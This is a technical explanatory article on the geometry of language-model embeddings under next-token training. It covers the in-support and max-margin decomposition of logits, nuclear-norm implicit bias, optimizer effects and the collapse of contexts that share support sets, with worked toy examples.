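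They also replaced the transformer they had trained on the small TinyStories dataset with a 20-layer feed-forward network with about eight times as many parameters. The new network's loss stayed roughly 0.01 nats above the entropy, compared with 0.0001 for the transformer, and it reproduced the coarse pattern of angles but not the fine one. So a large parameter count is not enough to make the context embeddings behave like free variables.

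The transformer's better match on this dataset is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the researchers created contexts with the same support set by replacing words in frequent contexts with synonyms. Those contexts may therefore share wording as well, and their embeddings could be similar because of the shared wording or the shared support set.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis reply that full training restores some of the content. Since every prefix counts as a separate context, a passage contributes its own next tokens and those of all its shorter prefixes. This helps to the extent that similar texts have similar continuations. But nothing in the objective links a context's words to its vector, so swapping the texts of two contexts while keeping their labels would not change the solution. The later spherical bag-of-words model restores this link.

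### Replacing gradient descent with a shrinking penalty

Zhao and colleagues use the limit of the regularization path, as λ shrinks to zero, as a stand-in for the direction that unregularized gradient descent would approach with unlimited training. Thrampoulidis proved that the two match when the context embeddings are fixed, which makes the loss convex. When W and H are both free, the loss is not convex in the weights, and Zhao and colleagues describe the path in a footnote as a heuristic proxy.

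The problem over L is convex if d is large enough, but gradient descent updates W and H rather than L, and it can get stuck. Suppose that in the small corpus, the second coordinate of every word and context embedding starts at zero. The gradient for this coordinate of the word embeddings is a combination of the same coordinates of the context embeddings, and vice versa, so all of them stay at zero. This leaves a one-dimensional model, in which the embeddings of A and B need opposite signs to reverse the odds of mat and sofa, but the same sign to push the probabilities of ran and slept toward zero. They can't do both, so the loss can never approach the entropy. A random start avoids this case, but a proof would have to rule out every way of getting stuck.

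The nearest general result concerns homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. The product WH is homogeneous with power two. Researchers have proved that when gradient descent trains such a network on two classes it can separate, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimizing the norm of the weights subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example (summarized in Gronich and Vardi, 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*).

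In the unconstrained features model, the weights with the smallest norm are those whose logits have the smallest nuclear norm, so minimizing the nuclear norm is the right kind of problem. But the KKT conditions are local, so a solution can satisfy them without being globally optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover sparse soft labels, because they violate its separation requirement, as they did for the ordinary SVM.

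Zhao's 2025 thesis, *The implicit geometry of language*, makes a stronger claim. According to its abstract, it proves that gradient descent makes contexts with identical support sets collapse to a shared direction in the unconstrained features model with its penalty. A fixed λ is not enough for this, since A and B are still about 51 degrees apart at λ = 0.01, so the claim also requires the penalty to go to zero. The abstract does not give the claim's conditions, so the paper's description of the path as a heuristic is the safer guide.

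In a numerical test, Zhao and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on the unconstrained features model with 10 tokens, 10 dimensions and 95 contexts. The loss came within about 0.0001 of the entropy, and the embeddings matched the predicted pattern. Because the run included a small weight penalty of 0.00001, it mainly shows that the optimizer can find the solution of the penalized problem, and is weaker evidence about training without a penalty.

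### What changes with Adam or Muon

The unconstrained features model adds the penalty to the loss, so Adam would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW, which instead leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* calls the first method coupled weight decay and the second decoupled weight decay, and notes that many modern optimizers use the decoupled form by default.

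Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW's limit points satisfy the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss with a cap on the absolute value of each weight. This constraint depends on the choice of coordinate axes, because rotating the embeddings can change their largest entry. The derivation of the Gram matrices from the singular value decomposition does not carry over to AdamW, because it uses Euclidean norms, which rotation preserves.

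Plain Adam is similarly biased toward the max norm when the context embeddings are fixed, the labels are one-hot and the denominator of Adam's update has no stability constant. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved this for any number of categories and showed that the margin converges at a rate of order t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps.

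With the constant included, the weights in their experiments moved first toward the max-norm solution and later toward the Euclidean one. At the usual constant of 10⁻⁸, Fan and colleagues consider the training needed to reach the later phase unrealistically long. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* adds that when Adam's updates begin to resemble gradient descent's, the classifier still has nearly the best max-norm margin and, if the two geometries differ, is still a definite distance from the Euclidean optimum.

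These results assume that every step uses the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies the opposite extreme, one example per step, and constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin solution. In general, the norm in which Adam maximizes the margin then depends on the data. Language-model training is somewhere between these cases because it uses large batches from a much larger corpus.

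Muon would change the problem in another way. It builds on spectral descent, which Fan and colleagues proved maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm of W. For networks with several weight matrices, Gronich and Vardi find that the relevant quantity is the largest of the matrices' spectral norms. If this carried over to the unconstrained features model, Muon would tend toward the W and H that achieve the required margins while keeping the larger of their spectral norms as small as possible.

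For a given L, the larger of the spectral norms of W and H is at least the square root of the spectral norm of L, because the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. W = UΣ^½ and H = Σ^½Qᵀ attain this bound. Muon would then keep the largest singular value of the logits small, whereas gradient descent keeps the sum of the singular values small. Limiting only the largest singular value does not favor a low-rank L. L would also no longer determine the Gram matrices, since the weaker patterns could be divided between W and H in many ways without increasing the larger spectral norm.

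The theorem covers only two categories, though. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that Muon sets the singular values of each update to exactly 1. Actual implementations only bring them close to 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses its spectral bias.

None of these results covers free context embeddings with sparse soft labels. The nuclear norm prediction applies to gradient descent, so the theory does not explain why transformers trained with AdamW should match it. They do match it to a considerable degree in the small experiments, which suggests that the main pattern of angles depends less on the norm than the derivation does.

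### Embeddings narrower than the vocabulary

A matrix with V rows has rank at most V. If d is at least V, the rank constraint on L therefore has no effect and the problem is convex. Even V − 1 dimensions are enough, because the best word embeddings always add up to zero. (The paper's summary prints the condition as "d ≥ V²", but the 2 is a footnote mark.)

Language models have far fewer embedding dimensions than tokens in their vocabularies. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the rank of its logit matrix is at most 768 for any set of contexts. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this restriction the softmax bottleneck in 2017.

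The restriction raises two separate problems, the first being whether the loss can still approach the entropy. Free context embeddings always allow a logit matrix L₁ with the correct log-odds and another, L₂, that separates in-support from off-support tokens. Zhao and colleagues show that the loss can approach the entropy if L₁ + ρL₂ has rank at most d for all sufficiently large ρ. In the small corpus this sum has rank 2, so two dimensions are enough for four tokens.

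If no support set has more than k tokens, 2k dimensions are enough, whatever the size of the vocabulary. We can give each token z a different number t(z) and use the powers t(z), t(z)², and so on up to t(z)^(2k) as its embedding. The entries of a context embedding are then the coefficients of a polynomial, and the logit of each token z is the value of that polynomial at t(z), up to a constant shared by all tokens.

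For a context with support set S, take the polynomial

−∏ (t − t(s))², with the product over all tokens s in S.

The first polynomial is zero at every in-support token and negative at every off-support token, as separability requires. A second polynomial, of degree at most k − 1, can take any values at the k in-support tokens, so it can be chosen to match their log-odds. Adding a large enough multiple of the first polynomial to the second brings the loss as close to the entropy as desired.

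With 768 dimensions, this construction covers support sets of up to 384 tokens. Short, frequent contexts such as "the" are difficult because they can have thousands of different next tokens in a large corpus. When many tokens lie close together on the curve, some gaps between logits become tiny, and the embeddings must be very large to widen them.

Even if a narrow model can bring its loss close to the entropy, its embeddings need not have the geometry that the theory derives for d ≥ V. Zhao and colleagues expect that a version of their result with a rank constraint exists, but they have not proved one. They note that d could be smaller if the max-margin logits of natural language have low rank.

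They did test narrower output embeddings, comparing 64 dimensions with 128 in a 10-layer transformer trained on the small TinyStories dataset, which has a vocabulary of 104 tokens. The loss approached the entropy more slowly with 64 dimensions, but the angles between contexts were similar. However, both versions had an internal width of 64, and an added linear layer set the output dimension. A linear layer can add only one independent direction, for a constant offset, so the logits had rank at most 65 even in the 128-dimensional version. The comparison therefore does not test the width condition directly. It does suggest that the geometry can still form when the rank is well below the vocabulary size, although 64 out of 104 is a mild restriction compared with 768 out of 50,257.

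Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a narrow model represents the d patterns with the largest singular values in the centered support matrix, which is S with each column's mean subtracted. They confirmed this on synthetic data, but with squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy. The result is expected for squared error, because keeping the d largest singular values gives the best rank-d approximation. With cross-entropy, however, widening any gap between in-support and off-support logits lowers the loss, and a weak pattern may be the only one that separates certain tokens. The suggestion also doesn't determine which patterns the model represents when many singular values are equal, as they are if every context has one next token and all tokens are equally common.

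### Training down to the entropy

The remaining premise is that training continues until the loss almost reaches its lower bound, which requires a network large enough to fit the data. A context with k in-support tokens has k − 1 independent log-odds. Since k is at most the number of times the context occurs, a corpus with n training pairs and m distinct contexts has at most n − m independent log-odds to fit.

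For the small TinyStories dataset, n − m is about 2,650. A standard four-layer transformer of width 128, the size Zhao and colleagues used, has roughly 800,000 parameters in its layers, far more than n − m. Large language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters, so this surplus is not guaranteed. In 2024, Liam Madden, Curtis Fox and Thrampoulidis derived upper and lower bounds on the memory capacity of transformers for next-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues still describe finding the model size needed to reach the entropy as an open challenge.

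A more basic objection is that developers may not want to reach the bound. It is the entropy of the training sample, not of the language, and a model that comes close to it has memorized the sample. If "plumber" never followed "her role as a" in training, the model gives it almost no probability in that context, and its loss is very large wherever the word follows that phrase in new text. The problem is worst for long contexts, most of which occur only once. The sample represents the language better for short, frequent contexts, and these may come closest to the regime the theory describes. In the character-level experiment, the loss generally got closer to its bound for shorter contexts.

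Zhao and colleagues reply that very long training may become practical as models grow and training becomes more efficient. They cite studies in which small networks began to generalize, or to learn hierarchical structure, only long after they had fitted their training data. It may help the theory more that, in their transformers on the two smallest datasets, the final pattern of angles appeared early in training. If this also happens in large models, the predictions could be useful well before the loss reaches its bound. But the loss in these experiments eventually reached the bound, so they can't show whether a model without the capacity to reach it would develop the same pattern.

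## Sparse and low-rank parts of the logits

When the context embeddings are free and have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, the penalized problem has a single unknown, the logit matrix L. The central result of Zhao and colleagues is that, as the penalty λ shrinks to zero, the best L takes the form

L ≈ Lⁱⁿ + R · Lᵐᵐ.

Lⁱⁿ and Lᵐᵐ are fixed matrices with one row per token and one column per context, and R is a number that grows without limit. Lⁱⁿ, the in-support component, gives the tokens that follow each context their observed proportions. Lᵐᵐ, the max-margin component, separates those tokens from all the others. As R grows, Lᵐᵐ makes up a growing share of the logits because Lⁱⁿ stays the same size.

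Thrampoulidis had proved a similar split for the output matrix W with fixed context embeddings, where the growing part depended on the positions of those embeddings. When the embeddings are free, the growing part depends only on the support matrix S, so in principle anyone with the corpus can compute both components without training a model.

### The in-support component

For any two tokens z and z′ that follow context j, the difference between their entries in Lⁱⁿ is log(pⱼ(z)/pⱼ(z′)). The off-support entries are zero, and the in-support entries of each column sum to zero. The entry for an in-support token is therefore the logarithm of its frequency minus the average log-frequency over the support set.

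In the corpus of twelve examples, mat and sofa follow context A with frequencies 3/4 and 1/4. The logarithms of these frequencies are −0.288 and −1.386, and subtracting their average, −0.837, gives the entries 0.549 and −0.549. Context B has the same two entries in the opposite order. In context C, ran and slept are equally frequent, so the whole column is zero.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote a small dataset by hand in which "Lily wants to try the" is followed by "soup" half the time and by "game" and "movie" a quarter of the time each. In the sparse part of the logits, the column for this context has 0.462 for "soup" and −0.231 for both "game" and "movie". A context with only one next token has a column of zeros, because there are no proportions to encode.

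Lⁱⁿ is sparse because it is zero wherever the frequency matrix P is zero. No part of the objective promotes sparsity, so these zeros come entirely from the data.

### The max-margin component

Lᵐᵐ is a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm ‖L‖\* among all V × m matrices that satisfy

L[z, j] − L[z′, j] = 0 for any two in-support tokens z and z′ of context j,

L[z, j] − L[v, j] ≥ 1 for any in-support token z and off-support token v of context j.

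These are the separability constraints from the problem with fixed embeddings, now written for the logits. The nuclear norm replaces the Euclidean norm of W because it equals the smallest possible penalty on W and H together. The result is a semidefinite program, which is a type of convex problem. Standard software can solve it for small corpora, but it requires a great deal of computation when V and m are large.

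S always satisfies the constraints because it has a 1 for every in-support token and a 0 for every other token. In the small corpus, its nuclear norm is 3.41. Subtracting ½ from every entry leaves the gaps unchanged and gives the columns (½, ½, −½, −½) for A and B and (−½, −½, ½, ½) for C. Each column is now plus or minus the same vector, so the matrix has rank one, and its nuclear norm falls to √3 ≈ 1.73. A test called a dual certificate confirms that no other matrix with the required gaps has a nuclear norm this small.

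As with fixed embeddings, the frequencies don't affect the max-margin solution. But a single misprint in which "ran" followed context A would add an equality constraint and change Lᵐᵐ, no matter how often A occurs.

### Adding the two components

The full decomposition for the small corpus is:

| Token | Lⁱⁿ: A | Lⁱⁿ: B | Lⁱⁿ: C | Lᵐᵐ: A | Lᵐᵐ: B | Lᵐᵐ: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.549 | −0.549 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −½ |
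| sofa | −0.549 | 0.549 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| ran | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ | ½ |

After context A, the logits of mat and sofa are 0.549 + R/2 and −0.549 + R/2, and those of ran and slept are both −R/2. The softmax then gives the two off-support tokens a combined probability of

2 exp(−R) / (2.309 + 2 exp(−R)),

where 2.309 is exp(0.549) + exp(−0.549).

| R | mat | sofa | ran and slept together |
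|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% | 13.4% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 56.9% | 19.0% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 24.9% | 0.6% |

*Mat* is exactly three times as likely as *sofa* at every value of R (the percentages in the table are rounded). Increasing R takes probability from *ran* and *slept* and divides it between *mat* and *sofa* in the same ratio.

Treated as long vectors, the matrices L and Lᵐᵐ are 32 degrees apart at R = 1 and 7 degrees apart at R = 5. The angle tends to zero as R grows because Lⁱⁿ has a fixed size.

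The formula describes L only when R is large. Suppose one token follows a context 999 times and another follows it once. Their entries in Lⁱⁿ are 3.45 and −3.45, and the off-support entries are zero. If Lᵐᵐ puts the in-support tokens exactly 1 above the others, the rare token scores higher than the off-support tokens only when R exceeds 3.45. Below that value, the formula would give the rare token a lower probability than tokens that never occurred. The max-margin component is the same for rare and common continuations, but their full logits are relatively close only when R is much larger than the differences in Lⁱⁿ.

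### Why the components are orthogonal

The counterpart of the data subspace for logit matrices is the set of V × m matrices in which each column is zero outside its context's support set and sums to zero. Lⁱⁿ belongs to this subspace. As before, any matrix that gives equal logits to all in-support tokens of each context is orthogonal to the subspace. Lᵐᵐ has this property because of the equality constraints, so it is orthogonal to Lⁱⁿ.

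In the small corpus, for example, column A of Lᵐᵐ has the same value, ½, for mat and sofa, and the two entries in Lⁱⁿ cancel, so the inner product is ½ · 0.549 − ½ · 0.549 = 0.

Components that are orthogonal in the data subspace can still share embedding coordinates, because the subspace consists of logit matrices, not embeddings. In the small corpus the coordinates happen to be separate, with one contrasting mat and sofa with ran and slept and the other contrasting mat with sofa. But if we add a context, "he unrolled the", that only mat follows, Lᵐᵐ must place mat above sofa in the new column, which is the same contrast between tokens that Lⁱⁿ uses in column A. The matrices remain orthogonal because the contrasts are in different columns, but both components can now use the same direction among the word embeddings.

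### The limit theorems

Zhao and colleagues state the result as two theorems, both of which assume d ≥ V. Let L(λ) be the best logit matrix for penalty λ. As λ tends to zero:

- the norm of L(λ) grows without bound, and L(λ)/‖L(λ)‖\* converges to Lᵐᵐ/‖Lᵐᵐ‖\* for some solution Lᵐᵐ of the margin problem;
- the loss converges to the entropy, and the projection of L(λ) onto the data subspace converges to Lⁱⁿ.

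The theorems don't show that the difference between the two sides of "≈", L(λ) − Lⁱⁿ − R · Lᵐᵐ, tends to zero, and in the small corpus it doesn't. At λ = 0.01, the gap between the off-support logits and the average in-support logit is about 4.0 in context C and 3.9 in A and B. As λ shrinks, both gaps grow without limit, but the difference between them tends to about 0.14. Lᵐᵐ has the same gap in all three contexts, so no value of R can fit all three exactly. Because the difference stays bounded while the gaps grow, it affects the direction of L(λ) less and less.

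### How the proof works

The proof solves an equivalent problem by minimizing the loss over all matrices of nuclear norm at most B and then letting B grow. It compares the full loss with an in-support loss, whose softmax includes only the tokens in each context's support set. Leaving out the other tokens makes every in-support probability larger, so the in-support loss is never higher than the full loss. The in-support loss also can't fall below the entropy, and within the data subspace it equals the entropy only at Lⁱⁿ. Adding a matrix orthogonal to that subspace leaves this loss unchanged, because it shifts all in-support logits of a context by the same amount.

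The loss of Lⁱⁿ + R · Lᵐᵐ is at most C exp(−R) above the entropy for some constant C. A larger B allows a larger R, so this loss approaches the entropy as B grows. The best matrix has a loss no higher than this, so its loss approaches the entropy too. The in-support loss lies between the entropy and the full loss, so it has the same limit. The part of the best matrix in the data subspace therefore converges to Lⁱⁿ. The norm of the whole matrix diverges because, if it stayed bounded, the loss would remain at least a fixed amount above the entropy.

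The limiting direction then follows by the same contradiction argument as for fixed embeddings, with the nuclear norm replacing the Euclidean norm. Only the inequalities matter in the limit, because the best matrix's component in the data subspace stays bounded and any violation of an equality therefore vanishes once the matrix is scaled down.

The earlier max-margin W was unique because the squared Euclidean norm is strictly convex. The nuclear norm isn't strictly convex, so the margin problem here may have several solutions. The argument shows that the direction of L approaches the set of solutions, but not which solution it approaches if there are several.

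### How fast R grows

If L minimizes the loss plus λ times its nuclear norm, the average off-support probability is at most λ times the nuclear norm of the centered support matrix. To see why, suppose we add a small multiple ε of the centered support matrix to L. This raises every in-support logit by ε relative to every off-support logit of the same context, so the loss falls by about ε times the average off-support probability. The nuclear norm of L rises by at most ε times the nuclear norm of the centered support matrix, and the penalty rises by at most λ times that amount. Since L is already optimal, the fall in the loss can't exceed the rise in the penalty. Dividing both by ε and letting ε go to zero gives the bound.

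For the small corpus, that nuclear norm is 1.73, so the bound at λ = 0.01 is 1.7 percent, and the actual probability is almost equal to the bound. Off-support probabilities fall roughly in proportion to exp(−R), so R grows only like the logarithm of 1/λ. Dividing λ by 100 raises R by about 4.6.

### From the shrinking penalty to gradient descent

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction (2026)* summarizes the result for free embeddings as the low-rank part dominating "as training progresses", a phrase Zhao and colleagues also use in their abstract. Strictly, the theorems describe how L changes as the penalty shrinks, which is only a proxy for training. For gradient descent on W and H together, the evidence is experimental.

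Zhao and colleagues tested both components in a simulation with 10 tokens, 10 dimensions and 95 contexts. They fixed the support sets, gave every context equal weight and drew the frequencies of the in-support tokens at random. The entropy was about 1.04 nats, slightly less than for a choice among three equally likely tokens. As the loss approached this entropy, the norms of W and H kept growing. The projection of the logits onto the data subspace stayed close to Lⁱⁿ, and the pattern of the full logit matrix came to match that of Lᵐᵐ. The researchers used the dual certificate to verify that Lᵐᵐ is exactly the centered support matrix in this case.

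The run's small weight penalty (0.00001) may be enough to explain the remaining loss gap of about 0.0001, since even perfect optimization could leave a gap about that large. With 10 tokens and 95 contexts, the nuclear norm of the centered support matrix is at most about 46, so the average off-support probability at the penalized optimum is below 0.05 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the in-support component in four-layer transformers trained on the small TinyStories dataset and on the handwritten dataset, which has 16 distinct contexts and 30 tokens. In both, the projection of the logits approached Lⁱⁿ as the loss neared the entropy. But the norm of the context embeddings grew more slowly than in the unconstrained features model. The researchers suspect this is due to layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size and which their transformers apply just before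 the output layer. To the extent that it keeps context embeddings from growing, larger logits require longer word embeddings, and the derivation's assumption that W and H share the growth equally no longer holds.

### Is the low-rank component really low-rank?

Zhao and colleagues call Lᵐᵐ low-rank because it minimizes the nuclear norm, which tends to favor low-rank matrices, but they note that "max-margin" would also describe it. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm can still have a higher rank than another matrix that satisfies the constraints.

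For example, with four tokens and four contexts, each followed by a different token, Lᵐᵐ has ¾ on the diagonal and −¼ everywhere else. It has rank 3, and its three nonzero singular values all equal 1, so its nuclear norm is 3. But two dimensions are enough to satisfy the constraints. We can put the four word embeddings at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and put each context at the same point as its token. The correct token then has a logit of 1, and the other three have logits of 0, −1 and 0. This matrix has rank 2, but its two nonzero singular values both equal 2, so its nuclear norm is 4, and the solution to the margin problem is Lᵐᵐ despite its higher rank.

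A rank of 3 is also the highest possible here, because each column of the best logit matrix sums to zero, which limits the rank to V − 1. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give the same limit for the centered support matrix. More generally, if every set of k tokens is the support set of exactly one context, all V − 1 singular values of Lᵐᵐ are equal, so the matrix has no low-rank structure.

Because of this limit, comparing the rank with the number of contexts can overstate how low it is. One of the TinyStories datasets in the experiments has 128 tokens and about 100,000 distinct contexts. Any centered logit matrix for it has rank at most 127 because of the vocabulary size, regardless of the nuclear norm. Comparing the rank with V − 1 is more informative. In the small corpus, Lᵐᵐ has rank 1 out of a possible 3 because the tokens form two groups that never share a context. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize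 that the support sets of natural language also allow low-rank solutions, but acknowledge that the evidence so far is indirect.

### Comparison with word2vec

The idea that word embeddings factor a matrix of corpus statistics is older than this theory. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg established it for word2vec in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). They studied the version of word2vec that uses negative sampling, which has no softmax over the vocabulary. It trains the embeddings to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other from pairs drawn at random. With enough dimensions, the best score for word z and context word j is

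w(z)·hⱼ = log( Pr(j, z) / (Pr(j) Pr(z)) ) − log k,

where k is the number of random pairs for each observed pair. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two words were independent.

In the small corpus, we can treat A, B and C as context words. Mat makes up a third of all next tokens but three quarters of those after A, so its PMI with A is log 2.25 ≈ 0.81. Sofa is equally common overall, but its PMI with A is log 0.75 ≈ −0.29. The two PMIs differ by log 3, as do the two words' entries for A in Lⁱⁿ. Unlike PMI, Lⁱⁿ does not correct for how common a word is overall. If extra contexts made mat twice as common in the corpus but left its share after A unchanged, its PMI with A would fall by log 2, while its entry in Lⁱⁿ would stay the same.

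Pairs that never occur matter more for the comparison. The word ran never follows A, so their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg found the best scores by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but for such a pair the derivative isn't zero at any finite score. One workaround they discuss is positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero. In context A, ran and sofa then both get zero, even though sofa follows A a quarter of the time.

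Zhao and colleagues liken Lⁱⁿ to positive PMI because both are zero for unobserved pairs. The resemblance is loose, since Lⁱⁿ keeps its negative entries and a separate component lowers the logits of unobserved pairs.

The analysis extends to negative sampling, whose loss can also approach a lower bound when the logits are the sum of a finite matrix and a growing one. The finite matrix equals PMI − log k on the observed pairs. The growing matrix must be zero on the observed pairs and negative on the others. This is stricter than the softmax condition, which allows any constant to be added to a column.

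That freedom can change the geometry. In the small corpus, suppose the entries for unobserved pairs must be −1 or lower. The growing matrix with the smallest nuclear norm then has the columns (0, 0, −1, −1) for A and B and (−1, −1, 0, 0) for C, so A and C are perpendicular, whereas in Lᵐᵐ they point in opposite directions.

### Models built from a sparse and a low-rank part

Brian Hutchinson, Mari Ostendorf and Maryam Fazel had already used a sparse-plus-low-rank structure in *A Sparse Plus Low Rank Maximum Entropy Language Model* (2012). Their model scores the next word with a matrix of weights on fixed features of the words and their contexts. They made this matrix the sum of two parts and explicitly trained one to be sparse and the other to be low-rank. According to Zhao and colleagues, this improved performance and interpretability, particularly when training data were limited.

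The low-rank and sparse parts represent different things in the two approaches. In Hutchinson and colleagues' model, the low-rank part captures frequent co-occurrences, and the sparse part captures infrequent words and special lexical items. In the decomposition of the logits, the low-rank part does not depend on how frequent a continuation is, and the sparse part contains the relative frequencies of all continuations, common or rare. The success of the earlier models is therefore not evidence that ordinary next-token training produces this decomposition.

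## Why contexts with the same possible next tokens align

In the small corpus, the columns for A and B are identical in the max-margin component of the logits and opposite in the in-support component. As the max-margin component comes to dominate, the embeddings of A and B should become more closely aligned. Zhao and colleagues call this effect subspace collapse. As the penalty λ shrinks to zero, the embeddings of two contexts with the same support set converge in direction, even if their next-token frequencies differ. "Subspace" refers to the orthogonal complement of the data subspace, where the growing max-margin component lies.

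### Equal support sets give equal columns

The constraints of the margin problem depend on a context only through its support set. Suppose that a matrix L solves the problem, and that two contexts with the same support set have different columns ℓ and ℓ′. Swapping the two columns gives a matrix that also satisfies the constraints. Its singular values are the same, because reordering the columns only reorders the patterns over contexts. The average of the original and swapped matrices has (ℓ + ℓ′)/2 in both places. It satisfies the constraints because they are linear, and its nuclear norm is no larger because the norm is convex. So there is always a solution in which the two contexts have equal columns.

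If two contexts have equal columns in Lᵐᵐ, their embeddings converge to the same direction. Let Lᵐᵐ = UΣQᵀ be the singular value decomposition. The context embeddings converge in direction to the columns of Σ^½Qᵀ, up to a rotation. Since Qᵀ = Σ⁻¹UᵀLᵐᵐ, equal columns of Lᵐᵐ give equal columns of Qᵀ, and therefore of Σ^½Qᵀ.

Zhao and colleagues prove that there is a minimizer whose embeddings align in this way. They don't prove this for every minimizer, because the margin problem may have several solutions and the averaging argument produces only one with equal columns. Their summary makes the stronger claim that all contexts with equal support sets converge.

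A small addition to the proof justifies the stronger wording. Replacing each of two different columns with their average makes the nuclear norm strictly smaller. For example, the one-row matrix (1, 0) has nuclear norm 1, while (½, ½) has nuclear norm about 0.71. In general, the nuclear norm of L is the trace of the square root of LLᵀ. Averaging columns ℓ and ℓ′ subtracts ½(ℓ − ℓ′)(ℓ − ℓ′)ᵀ from LLᵀ, which lowers that trace unless ℓ = ℓ′. A matrix with unequal columns therefore can't be a solution.

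Conversely, contexts with different support sets never share a limiting direction, although the angle between them may be small if the sets overlap. In each column of Lᵐᵐ, the largest entries are exactly those of the in-support tokens. If two embeddings point the same way, their columns are positive multiples of each other, so their largest entries belong to the same tokens and the contexts have the same support set. The abstract of Zhao's thesis likewise describes the embedding space as partitioned by support pattern.

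One exception is a context that every token in the vocabulary follows at least once. It has no off-support tokens, so its column in Lᵐᵐ is zero and the theorem does not specify a limiting direction for its embedding.

By the same argument, the word embeddings of mat and sofa align, as they did with fixed context embeddings.

### Parallel vectors that predict opposite odds

A and B point the same way in the limit, but they must still give mat and sofa opposite odds. Working out the embeddings for the toy logits L = Lⁱⁿ + R · Lᵐᵐ shows how both are possible.

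The singular value decomposition of L has two layers. One has strength √3 R and the pattern (1, 1, −1)/√3 over the contexts A, B and C. The other has strength log 3 and the pattern (1, −1, 0)/√2. The balanced factorization multiplies each pattern by the square root of its strength, which gives the context embeddings

A = (√(R/√3), √(½ log 3)),

B = (√(R/√3), −√(½ log 3)),

C = (−√(R/√3), 0).

The second coordinate is 0.74 for A and −0.74 for B, whatever the value of R. As R grows, the two vectors move outwards along parallel lines 1.48 apart. The angle between them shrinks only because both vectors get longer.

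The constant difference is enough for the model to match the frequencies. The word embeddings of mat and sofa differ by (0, 1.48), so the growing first coordinate cancels when we subtract their logits. The result is 1.48 × 0.74 ≈ log 3 in context A and −log 3 in context B. The alignment therefore does not reduce accuracy.

The distance between A and B may even shrink in other corpora. If we add the context "he unrolled the", which only "mat" follows, training keeps pushing the word embeddings of "mat" and "sofa" further apart, so a smaller and smaller difference between A and B is enough to produce the same log-odds.

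Subspace collapse depends on the factorization as well as on the logits. Stretching the second coordinate of the context embeddings by √R and shrinking that of the word embeddings by the same factor would leave the logits unchanged but keep A and B at a fixed angle. The penalty prevents this by balancing the factorization. Without a penalty, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix WᵀW − HHᵀ constant, so embeddings that start out small stay nearly balanced.

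### How slowly the directions merge

The dot product of A and B is R/√3 − ½ log 3, and the squared length of each is R/√3 + ½ log 3. Their cosine similarity is therefore

cos(A, B) = (R/√3 − ½ log 3) / (R/√3 + ½ log 3).

| R | Loss above the entropy (nats) | cos(A, B) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.025 | 89° |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.68 | 47° |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.83 | 34° |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.98 | 11° |

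At R = 10, the loss is within 0.00004 nats of its bound, so training would normally stop, but the contexts are still 34 degrees apart. Reducing the remaining excess by another factor of 100 would raise R to 14.6 but reduce the angle only to 29 degrees. Soudry and colleagues found the same slow convergence for one-hot labels.

The embeddings also align more slowly than the logit columns as R grows. At R = 10, columns A and B of the logit matrix are 9 degrees apart. The factorization takes the square root of each layer's strength, so the weaker layer matters relatively more in the embeddings than in the logits. The angle between logit columns shrinks like 1/R, while the angle between embeddings shrinks like 1/√R.

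Reaching R = 100 would take on the order of 10⁴³ steps if the small corpus behaved like the case analyzed in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026). That analysis covers a single context with a fixed embedding and k equally likely next tokens, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Late in training, the KL divergence falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, while the gap between in-support and off-support logits grows only like log t. Adam and normalized gradient descent could reach R = 100 far sooner, but in 32-bit arithmetic the computed loss of the small corpus stops changing at about R = 17, where the cosine is 0.89.

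Contexts with many possible next tokens should be among the last to align. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, the gap for a context with k possible next tokens initially grows at a rate of 1/k. When k is much smaller than the vocabulary, the KL divergence at a given late time is roughly proportional to k. They also considered training on one sampled token at a time, which scatters the logits of in-support tokens around their common mean and, for k above 1, leaves the loss higher than it would be without noise. The scatter is in the part of the logits that encodes frequencies, so it presumably keeps contexts with the same support set a little further apart than the toy formula predicts.

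A large vocabulary has the opposite effect. With 50,000 tokens and 10 equally likely continuations, the model needs a gap of about 13 to get within 0.01 nats of the bound, because there are so many off-support tokens. In the small corpus, a gap of 4.5 is enough. The same loss can therefore occur with a much larger R, although the difference grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size.

The frequencies affect how fast the cosine approaches its limit, but not the limit itself. If the odds of mat to sofa were 99 to 1 in context A and 1 to 99 in B, the term ½ log 3 in the formula would become ½ log 99, and the cosine at R = 10 would be 0.43 instead of 0.83. If the two words were equally likely in both contexts, the cosine would be 1 at every R.

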